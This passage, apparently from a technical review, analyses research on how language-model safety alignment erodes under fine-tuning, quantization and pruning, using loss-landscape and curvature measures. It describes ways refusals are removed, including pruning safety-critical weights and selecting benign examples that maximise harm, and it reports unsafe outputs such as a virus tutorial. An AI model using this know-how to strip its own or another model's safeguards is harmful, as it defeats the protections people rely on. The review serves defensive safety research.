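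Keyword matching could produce a sharp edge by itself, because a model that writes gibberish gives no stock refusals and so counts as completely unsafe. Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a judge model, Llama Guard 2, and with a second set of harmful requests, and the basin remained. Sample answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat also show that beyond the edge there is a zone where the model is fluent but unsafe, before it breaks down further out. At α = −0.25, the model solved an arithmetic problem correctly and began a tutorial on creating computer viruses. At +0.25, it still refused to write the tutorial, although it got confused by the arithmetic. At ±0.5, it produced only fragments. The basin account describes where refusals stop, but it doesn't explain why a competent harmful answer replaces them.

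Peng and colleagues thought the basin shape was unique to safety. When they moved Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights along a random direction and tested the model on algebra, history and foreign policy, its scores changed gradually, and the algebra score even peaked at α = 0.2. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that these scores changed gradually because they were based on answer probabilities, which vary smoothly. When they instead scored whether Qwen2.5-7B's written answers were correct, they found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too.

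The flat floor may therefore come partly from yes-or-no scoring, which doesn't capture a drop in the probability of refusal. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that scoring doesn't fully explain it, because noise in the weights often changed the wording of a refusal without turning it into compliance. But this only shows that many different answers count as refusals, and refusal could still have become less probable.

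### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarize each map in one number, VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation):

VISAGE = average of (S_max − S(α)), over points where S(α) < S_max.

S is the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, S_max is 100, and α is drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. Results are averaged over three random directions, which gave nearly the same values as eight.

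A higher score is supposed to mean the model will stay safer under fine-tuning. However, the formula excludes every point where all harmful requests succeed, so it measures the basin's depth more than its width. A model with an attack success rate of 0% over half the range and 100% over the rest would score 100, the same as a model that refused every harmful request across the whole range.

The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the prompt lowered the score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 74.1 to 20.8, so a basin depends on both the weights and the prompt.

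Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples for five passes and tested them on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | ASR before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE ended up slightly safer each time, but this is weak support. With only two models, even a random score would rank them correctly half the time. The gap after fine-tuning was at most four points, and the models differed by 2.3 points before it.

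A later result goes against the VISAGE score, which ranks Llama-3-8B-Instruct above Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both models on the same mix of 90% news classification and 10% harmful examples. Afterwards, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 73.6% of malicious instructions and Llama-2 to 17.6%.

### Following fine-tuning across the map

A random slice is useless for tracking fine-tuning, because the path of training is almost perpendicular to it and every checkpoint lands near zero. Peng and colleagues instead use the line from the aligned weights θ₀ to the final fine-tuned weights θ_T. With d = θ_T − θ₀, a checkpoint θ_t has the position

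α_t = (θ_t − θ₀)ᵀd / ‖d‖².

The coordinate is 0 at the start of training and 1 at the end. A two-dimensional map also uses a second fine-tuned model, after removing the part of its direction that overlaps with the first model's direction.

They mapped two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trained on 100 harmful examples and the other on the same examples plus 100 safe ones. Each pass through the harmful data moves the first version farther from the aligned weights until it leaves the basin, while the second version stays inside. After the mixed training, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.3% for Vicuna, even though that training lasted ten passes and the harmful-only training lasted five.

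The map is poor evidence for the basin account, though it makes the process easy to picture. A line from a safe model to an unsafe one has to cross an edge somewhere, whatever caused the change. The forgetting account also predicts that safe examples would work, since mixing in earlier data is the standard remedy for forgetting. Finally, a two-dimensional map can't show any movement off its plane.

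### Is the basin narrow?

The basin is wide in random directions. Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused harmful requests after its weights were moved by 25% of their norm in one random direction. Yet five steps of fine-tuning on ten harmful examples take the model out of the basin, even though they move the weights by at most about 1.25%.

Chen, Wei and colleagues provide distances for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and call the model's surroundings a σ-basin if its average score barely falls. At σ = 0.003, its safety score on AdvBench averaged at least 0.9 out of 1. Noise of this size moves 7 billion weights by a total distance of

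0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 251.

The paper also gives noise levels of 0.01 and 0.03 in places, but 0.003 fits its raw results best, since coding scores were already zero at 0.006.

| Move from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| To Alibaba's long-context version | 152 |
| To the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
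| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stays within the basin. But by this measure the base model is also well inside it, at about a tenth of the radius from the aligned weights. The base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma answer most harmful requests, and if Qwen's does the same, an unsafe model lies inside a region that tests with random noise suggest is safe. The radius of 251 describes typical directions, and the directions toward the base model and of harmful fine-tuning are not typical.

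The reason is the number of dimensions. A random step spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all n dimensions, so any given k-dimensional subspace receives a share k/n of the squared length and √(k/n) of the length. For ten dimensions out of 7 billion,

√(10 / (7 × 10⁹)) ≈ 0.00004.

Suppose safety depends mainly on ten directions. Random noise of length 251 moves the weights only about 0.0095 within that ten-dimensional subspace. The AdvBench run moved them 0.071 in total. If all of that movement were within the subspace, it would be more than seven times as large as the noise's movement there, even though the noise was 3,500 times longer overall. To move the weights that far within the subspace, a random step would need a length of about 1,900, which is more than the estimated length of the model's entire weight vector.

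Ten is only an illustrative number, and real fine-tuning doesn't move the weights only along a few directions. But the calculation shows why random slices, however many, can't rule out a sharp drop in safety nearby. Chen, Wei and colleagues report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave safety scores unchanged at one of their noise levels. That result is compatible with safety falling extremely steeply along a few directions.

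They used gradient steps to search for such directions. Along the most damaging one they found, performance collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. They also moved the weights different distances along the directions of three actual fine-tuning runs. The direction toward the long-context version behaved like a random one. The basin was narrower and sharper along the Alpaca direction. Along the AdvBench direction, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

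They found the same selectivity with training on insecure code. Earlier researchers had shown that fine-tuning a model to write code with hidden security flaws could make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from insecure code than along the one from secure code, while the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide along both. This explains how a model could lose its safety behavior and keep its abilities, but not why the gradient from insecure code points in a direction where the safety basin is narrow.

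The basin's width in random directions may still matter for benign fine-tuning, which resembles a random move more than harmful fine-tuning does. Qwen2.5-0.5B had hardly any basin, and the 32-billion-parameter version had one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version. This fits the earlier results on Qwen3, in which the larger model held up better under benign fine-tuning but not under harmful fine-tuning. Chen, Wei and colleagues also found a much smaller safety basin in Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model than in those of Llama and Qwen, and Ministral-8B reached the highest ASR of the eight models in the benign fine-tuning comparison. However, these results come from separate studies and match only loosely, and Ministral-8B was already the least safe of the eight before fine-tuning.

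### A guarantee and wider-basin training

Chen, Wei and colleagues prove that a basin limits how much damage fine-tuning can do in any direction. Let p be the average safety score of the aligned model under noise, Δ the weight change from fine-tuning, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Then the average score of the fine-tuned model under the same noise is at least

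Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ).

The proof works because a score averaged over noise can change only at a limited rate as the weights move, even if the original score changes abruptly.

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 61% after a move of 0.003 and only 2% after a move of 0.01. Even the short AdvBench run went seven times farther than that, and Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. The guarantee is so weak because it has to cover the worst direction, where the basin may be thousands of times narrower than in a typical direction. It also applies to the fine-tuned model with noise added to its weights, not the model a user would normally run.

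A wider basin would strengthen the guarantee, so the researchers tried to create one by adding fresh noise to the weights at every step of pretraining. The noise favors weights that still perform well when changed slightly. They pretrained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model this way, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Its loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 after ordinary pretraining, and it learned the new task about as quickly. This suggests the method could help limit forgetting in general, but the experiment only measured text prediction in a small model and did not test whether an aligned model would keep its refusals.

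### Staying on the alignment direction

In *AsFT*, Yang and colleagues measure how far a model can move in each of two directions before it fails a safety threshold. The first is the alignment direction, which they define as the difference between aligned and base weights. The second is the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

| Model | Tolerated step, alignment direction | Tolerated step, harmful direction |
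|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

Llama-2 tolerates a change of about 1% of the size of its weights in the harmful direction, close to the 1.25% that five steps of fine-tuning could cover. The tolerance along the alignment direction is 13 to 67 times greater, but the measure uses only the farther of the basin's two edges on each line. One direction along the alignment line leads back to the base model, so the wide margin is probably in the opposite direction, where Perin and colleagues moved their models when they extended alignment.

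AsFT adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for movement perpendicular to the alignment direction:

total loss = task loss + λ‖Δ_⊥‖².

Δ_⊥ is the perpendicular part of the weight change and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the news-classification mix, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2 fell from 17.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.0% with AsFT, and accuracy on the news task was the same. For Llama-3 the share fell from 73.6% to 15.2%, and for Qwen-2 from 49.2% to 5.2%.

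AsFT works in these tests, but the explanation for it is doubtful. Yang and colleagues argue that moving perpendicular to the alignment direction endangers safety, because harmful fine-tuning is almost exactly perpendicular to it. But nearly every random direction is also almost exactly perpendicular to it, and random moves of the same size do no harm. If the alignment direction is a single line through weight space, AsFT penalizes almost the whole update and may work mainly by keeping the weights close to their starting values.

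The AsFT ablation doesn't settle this. Penalizing only movement *along* the alignment direction left the share of unsafe answers high, which is expected if harmful fine-tuning barely moves the weights in that direction. A penalty on the whole update, regardless of direction, would be a better control. The closest comparison is with Lisa, a defense that includes a penalty for moving away from earlier weights. Averaged across several proportions of harmful data, 14.5% of answers were unsafe with Lisa and 4.1% with AsFT. This favors AsFT's choice of direction, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

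### Noise, quantization and pruning

Developers often compress a model after training. Quantization stores its weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes some weights or layers. If safety basins are wide in most directions, refusals should survive mild compression that isn't aimed at them, then collapse once the compression is heavy enough.

Quantization moves the weights a long way compared with fine-tuning. Suppose a 4-bit format has 16 values spaced 0.008 apart, from −0.06 to 0.06. The typical rounding error is then 0.008/√12 ≈ 0.0023 per weight. Over 7 billion weights, this adds up to a distance of about 193, or nearly 12% of the length of the weight vector in the earlier example. Five steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples move the weights at most one-ninth as far.

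The effect on safety is nevertheless much smaller. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways and scored its answers with two judge models. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | ASR, HarmBench judge | ASR, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
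| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Weight noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% |

Quantizing the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled the attack success rate (ASR), but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can raise it by 85 points. This fits a basin that is wide in most directions and narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. However, the ASR rose gradually with the amount of noise, without the sharp edge of a safety basin, and the damage to the model's language ability also grew gradually.

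Rounding errors also don't affect the model quite like random noise does. The 4-bit weights raised perplexity less than the weakest noise did, but they raised the ASR more than noise at level 1.5. At least in this model, the pattern of rounding errors weakens refusals more than its effect on fluency would suggest.

Qwen2-7B-Instruct was much less safe to begin with, and quantizing its weights to 4 bits lowered its ASR only from 29.7% to 27.7% with the HarmBench judge. When Liu and colleagues also quantized its activations (the numbers passed between layers) to 4 bits, the model broke and its perplexity rose to 3,232. Its ASR was 0% with the HarmBench judge, 72.3% with Llama Guard 3 and 100% with keyword matching. If a map includes broken models, its outer region can therefore look perfectly safe or perfectly unsafe depending on the scorer.

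Other results on quantization are mixed. In *Q-resafe* (2025), the ASR was 19.2% with an 8-bit format and 23.9% and 35.2% with two 4-bit formats, so the choice of format matters as well as the number of bits. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites earlier work in which quantization removed safety behavior while perplexity stayed low, as in the fluent but unsafe zone of Llama-2's map. But *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that moderate quantization may make some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) less effective. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna often failed after a slight random change to the weights. The 2026 review also reports that larger models behave more consistently across quantization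 methods, as would be expected if their basins were wider.

Pruning can do more damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing whole layers from small models cut their refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. The effect also depends on which weights are removed. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, at a pruning ratio of 30%, refusal rates were up to 50% higher when the method spared the circuits most important for alignment. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning chosen to reduce unsafe behavior raised the refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2%. The radius of a basin therefore cannot predict whether pruning will weaken or strengthen refusals.

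## Curvature and the weight directions that safety depends on

An aligned model can stay safe after a large random change to its weights but lose its safety behavior after a small change from fine-tuning if safety depends on a few steep directions that fine-tuning follows and random noise mostly misses. A random step of length η changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½η² times the average eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F, while a step of the same length in the steepest direction changes it by about ½η² times the largest eigenvalue. This does not explain which directions are steep, or why training on ordinary data would move the weights along them.

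### Removing the weights behind refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early attempt to locate what refusals depend on, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight w by

|w × ∂L/∂w|,

a first-order estimate of how much the loss L would change if they set that weight to zero. They computed one score on harmful requests paired with refusals and another on ordinary instructions paired with answers, then removed the weights that ranked high on the first score but not on the second.

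Removing less than 3% of the smaller model's weights raised the ASR to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Wei and colleagues found that safety also depends on a few of the 4,096 directions within each weight matrix. Removing the six directions in each matrix that matter most for refusals, after excluding any overlap with the 96 that matter most for ordinary answers, raised the ASR to 71% and left accuracy at 58%.

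The researchers had to exclude the weights that ordinary answers need. When they chose which weights to remove by safety score alone, refusals disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%. The weights that matter most for refusals evidently matter for language in general too.

Later papers often cite the 3% figure in support of the fragility account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Three percent of the model's 7 billion weights is about 200 million, far more than a few directions. If these weights are of typical size, setting them to zero also changes the weight vector by √0.03, or about 17%, of its length, compared with at most 1.25% for five steps of fine-tuning.

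Freezing the important weights also did little to protect the model. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. With ten examples, freezing 48% of all weights lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 53% to 34%. With 100 examples, the ASR was 94% with or without freezing 48%, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, we can't predict which weight changes will end refusals just by knowing which weights produce them.

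### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety occupies a separate set of directions. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the aligned and base versions, ranked its directions by how much of the change each accounted for, and treated the top-ranked directions as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace.

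Neither the harmful updates nor the mathematics updates were concentrated in the subspace. If it were specific to safety, the harmful ones should have been. Both kinds had slightly more effect along the top directions than equally large updates had along random ones. The mathematics updates improved mathematics more, and the harmful updates did more harm. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a five-point scale with the top directions and 3.56 with random ones.

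Removing the candidate directions didn't work as a defense either. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and then deleted the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they deleted random directions, and mathematics scores fell faster. The main directions of the mathematics and harmful updates also overlapped more with each other than either did with those of the alignment update.

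These results count against defenses that try to filter out a safety subspace, but they don't refute the fragility account. The researchers chose directions by how far alignment had moved the weights, not by how steeply safety changes along them, and a large movement can equally indicate a flat direction. The fragility account also doesn't require safety to have its own separate directions. If refusals and mathematics share sensitive directions, that would help explain how training on mathematics can damage refusals. Mathematical ability would survive because the training data keep correcting it.

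Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) claim the opposite in *LSSF*, arguing that aligned models have a low-rank safety subspace that is separate from general abilities and stays stable during fine-tuning. They estimated the subspace from a model's internal activations on harmful requests and refusals. To repair a fine-tuned model, they trained another copy on 500 harmful examples, reversed the resulting weight change, and added only the part inside the subspace. In a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to classify news, this raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 4% to 100% and lowered classification accuracy only from 86% to 85%. Accuracy was 69% with an earlier method that adds the whole reversed change.

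The filter clearly removes something that harms the news task, but successful repair doesn't show that the remaining directions serve safety alone. A subspace estimated from activations can also differ from one estimated from weight differences, so both papers could be right about the subspaces they measured.

### How curvature could bend the path of fine-tuning

If the steep directions are few and unrelated to the user's task, fine-tuning should move the weights very little along them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in four steps that this is true at first, but that curvature then bends the path of fine-tuning toward those directions.

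The first is the cost of a weight change Δ. They measure it by the KL divergence between the outputs of the aligned and changed models, averaged over the requests that test a given safety behavior. This is zero when Δ = 0 and can never be negative, so its slope at the aligned weights is zero. The second-order expansion then leaves

cost ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

To treat this as a loss of safety, they assume that the aligned model matches the ideal answers exactly, though they show that a weaker condition is enough.

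The next assumption is that F is close to low-rank, with a few eigenvalues of at least λ and the rest near zero. If P projects a vector onto the steep directions, those with the large eigenvalues, then Δ increases the loss by at least about ½λ‖PΔ‖². Only movement within those directions changes the loss much.

In the third step, Springer and colleagues assume that the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss is almost perpendicular to the steep directions at the aligned weights, so Pg is close to zero. A defense that checks only the first gradient would therefore detect no danger.

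The last step follows the weights over time. Treat training as a smooth flow in which the weights always move at velocity −g, so that the time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. As the weights move, the gradient changes too, at a rate that depends on H, the Hessian of the *fine-tuning* loss. To second order,

Δ(t) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term stays outside the steep directions, but the second need not. If Hg has a component within them, then

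‖PΔ‖ ≈ ½t²‖PHg‖, and the cost is at least about ⅛λ‖PHg‖²t⁴.

The movement into the steep directions grows as t², and squaring it gives a cost that grows as t⁴.

The two-parameter trough from earlier shows the effect. The refusal loss is 50θ₁² + ½θ₂², so θ₁ is the steep direction. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −θ₂ + θ₁θ₂. At (0, 0), this loss slopes only along θ₂, the flat direction of the refusal loss. But once θ₂ is positive, the product term makes the fine-tuning loss slope along θ₁ too. After a short training time t from (0, 0), the position is roughly θ₂ = t and θ₁ = −½t².

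| t | θ₁ | Refusal loss from θ₁ | Refusal loss from θ₂ | Refusal loss if training headed along θ₁ from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 8 |

Each doubling of t multiplies the loss from the bent path by 16. If training instead moves straight along the steep direction, as it would in this example with a fine-tuning loss of −θ₁, each doubling multiplies the loss by only 4.

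### Does the damage grow as the fourth power of time?

Springer and colleagues present the t⁴ law as an explanation for sudden safety failures, but a fourth power grows slowly at first. In the table, safety loss along the bent path is 400 times smaller than along the direct one at t = 0.1, and still 25 times smaller at t = 0.4. So the law fits models that keep refusing for a while and then fail abruptly. It doesn't fit collapse in the first few steps, and Springer and colleagues cite cases where refusals dropped sharply within five.

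The theory can explain early collapse on explicitly harmful data, where the gradient overlaps with the steep directions from the start. It treats this as a separate case in which the KL cost grows as t². Benign data are a harder test. In the run from Cao and colleagues described earlier, the ASR rose 22 points over 200 steps, 9 of them in the first 25. If damage had grown as t⁴ throughout, the first eighth of the run would have done only 1/4,096 of it, or 1/64 under a t² law. The comparison is rough, because the ASR is not the same as the KL cost and the expansion covers only short times. Still, damage that comes early and then levels off looks more like the result of overlap from the start than of a path that gradually bends toward the steep directions.

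The theorem is also weaker than a simple claim of t⁴ growth. It gives a lower bound with error terms subtracted. The bound on movement into the steep directions is a t² term minus a term in t, which accounts for any initial overlap with those directions, and a term in t³. The bound on the loss of safety has another error term of order t³. These errors outweigh the main terms when t is very small, so the bound is uninformative there, and the expansion breaks down when t is large. The t⁴ term may dominate somewhere in between, but the proof doesn't establish that a real training run passes through that range.

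The loss of alignment that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only if their conditions hold, including that Hg points partly into the steep directions. They didn't measure this in any model because they thought the second-order calculation would take too much computation. However, Hg alone can be approximated from two gradients, one at the aligned weights and one a small step away along g. Finding the steep directions of F is harder because F is so large.

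### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues test whether F is low-rank and whether overlap with its steep directions predicts harm, but they don't test the exponent.

For the first question, they estimated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is guaranteed, because a matrix estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the informative result is how quickly those 100 fall.

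For the second, they calculated an overlap score for each weight matrix. With R for the random projection and ΔW for the weight change from fine-tuning, written out as one long vector, the score is

(RΔW)ᵀF(RΔW).

This is the quadratic term from the theory without the factor of ½. Two small models were fine-tuned on seven datasets, and a judge model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

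| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
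| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the overlap score separated the bad-advice and harmful datasets from the benign ones, except for the selected Alpaca set. That set made both models much more harmful, but its overlap score was close to those of the benign datasets. They suggest that the random projection added noise or that Alpaca is too varied. School mathematics also fits the pattern poorly, because it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42 even though it belongs to the benign group, for which they report low overlap.

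Under LoRA, the score no longer tracked harmfulness clearly. The researchers hypothesize that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which makes the original F a poor guide. The LoRA results also show that fine-tuning does not inevitably weaken safety, since two of the three benign datasets left Llama's harmfulness at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before fine-tuning.

Springer and colleagues recommend using the score to assess risk before deployment. But the score requires ΔW, so a developer can calculate it only after fine-tuning, when they could also test the model on harmful requests. And because the score uses only the total weight change, a high score doesn't show whether fine-tuning moved the weights along the steep directions from the first step or turned toward them later.

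### Gradients that conflict with safety

Guo and colleagues studied how little benign data it takes to erode safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with versions they had trained further on 256 or 10,000 refusals. They then trained all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, or 25 gradient steps. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in the original Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% in the original Qwen. The extra safety training had lowered the ASR to 0% but gave little lasting protection. After the same 25 steps, the versions trained on 10,000 extra refusals had ASRs of 59.6% and 67.5%.

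One explanation is that some ordinary examples pull the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on example z with learning rate η. To first order, its loss on another example z′ falls by

η g(z)·g(z′),

where g is the gradient for each example. If z is a harmless list of tips and z′ is a harmful answer, a large positive product means that learning the list also makes the harmful answer more likely.

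He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to find risky examples in Alpaca and Dolly. They calculated gradients for Llama-2-7B-Chat over the first ten tokens of each answer and ranked the examples by how similar their gradients were to those of ten harmful answers. In a second ranking, they subtracted each example's similarity to safe responses to the same requests. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from the top or bottom of each ranking.

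| Ranking of Alpaca examples | ASR, top 100 | ASR, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to harmful answers | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Similarity to harmful answers minus similarity to safe responses | 66.5% | 3.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 random examples gave 13.0%, and on 100 explicitly harmful ones, 65.8%. The most damaging examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Benign Samples Matter!* that outliers in a benign dataset can push the weights into harmful regions.

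Guo and colleagues tested whether avoiding such examples would prevent the collapse. In Llama-3.1-8B and its two further-aligned versions, the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data still produced attack success rates of 52.7% to 54.5%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Examples chosen with Guan and colleagues' selection method produced rates of 61.8% to 70.6%, and in one version these examples, which were meant to be safer, produced a higher rate than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the collapse is but is not necessary for it.

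Guo and colleagues' test is too weak to support that conclusion. The first method ranks examples only by similarity to harmful data. The same ranking failed for He and colleagues, whose bottom 100 examples gave 53.1%. Their bottom set became safe only after they also took safe responses into account. Guo and colleagues' "low-conflict" examples may therefore have contained plenty of conflict.

He and colleagues' result is also a problem for the bending theory. They used only gradients from the start of training to separate data that raised the ASR to 66.5% from data that raised it to 3.8%. For Alpaca at least, the dangerous overlap seems to exist from the first step. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) offers similar evidence. It found that during benign fine-tuning, drift toward "danger directions" accumulated as safety eroded, while the "safety directions" remained unchanged.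 Small overlaps that add up over many steps could produce this pattern without curvature.

### Flatter after alignment, sharper after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues also measured how curvature changes during alignment and fine-tuning, estimating F from 100 harmful requests and, for comparison, 100 science questions.

Curvature was more concentrated for safety than for science knowledge. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27% for science. In the next-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. This supports Springer and colleagues' premise that F is low-rank. Both estimates used 100 examples, so the small sample can't explain the difference between safety and science.

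The absolute size of the eigenvalues seems to contradict the idea that alignment sits on a sharp ridge. Further safety training on the 10,000 refusals made the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundred times smaller in most layers. This training appears to have started from the released Instruct model, so the change reflects the effect of extra alignment, not of all the training since the base model.

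The two findings are compatible because one concerns how curvature compares across directions and the other concerns its overall size. Dividing the refusal loss in the two-parameter trough by 100 gives 0.5θ₁² + 0.005θ₂². The loss is still a hundred times steeper along θ₁ than along θ₂, but any given move raises it by only a hundredth as much as before. Alignment can likewise leave safety dependent on a few directions while making all of them flatter. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning preserves the geometric structure of the loss landscape for harmful content, which would be consistent with relative curvature staying the same while its overall size changes.

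However, the flattening doesn't slow the collapse the way the theory predicts. If the loss of safety grows as λt⁴, a model with a hundredth of the curvature should take about 100^¼, or 3.2, times as long to lose the same amount. If the fine-tuning updates overlap with the sensitive directions from the start, it should take ten times as long. Yet the flatter Llama reached an ASR of 59.6% after the same 25 steps. Curvature at the aligned weights is evidently a poor guide to how the model will behave after fine-tuning has moved them.

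One reason may be that curvature changes during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest safety eigenvalue in one of the last layer's weight matrices rose by a factor of 11.2, while most middle layers became even flatter. For science questions, the same matrix sharpened by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the final stage of processing, which turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Springer and colleagues' proof allows F to change during training only as a modest correction, and an elevenfold increase is too large to count as one.

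Some of these changes may only reflect how confident the model is. Suppose a single number z determines the probability p of a refusal, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and Guo and colleagues build F from squared slopes like this one, using fixed refusals as the answers. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the squared slope falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The loss then looks a hundred times flatter, even though the same weight change still moves z as far. The requests also came from the dataset used for the extra safety training, where the aligned model should be especially confident.

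By the same arithmetic, the measured curvature rises when fine-tuning makes refusals less likely, so the sharpening could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Lower confidence can't be the whole explanation, because it alone would sharpen every layer by the same factor, and the middle layers became flatter. But Guo and colleagues compared models only before and after fine-tuning. Measurements during the 25 steps would show whether the last layer sharpens before refusals disappear.

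### How much depends on the training settings

Guo and colleagues describe safety as far more fragile than other abilities, but Llama also lost accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen is better evidence that safety is especially fragile, because its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% while its ASR rose by 56 points.

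They repeated the experiment with LoRA and with ASAM, a training method that favors flat regions of the fine-tuning loss. Sharpness-aware methods like ASAM first move the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss most, calculate the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

| Model | ASR before | 100 examples: all weights / LoRA / ASAM | 5,000 examples: all weights / LoRA / ASAM |
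|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% / 2.4% / 63.3% | 71.2% / 44.8% / 68.5% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% / 24.5% / 77.6% | 74.8% / 58.8% / 67.3% |
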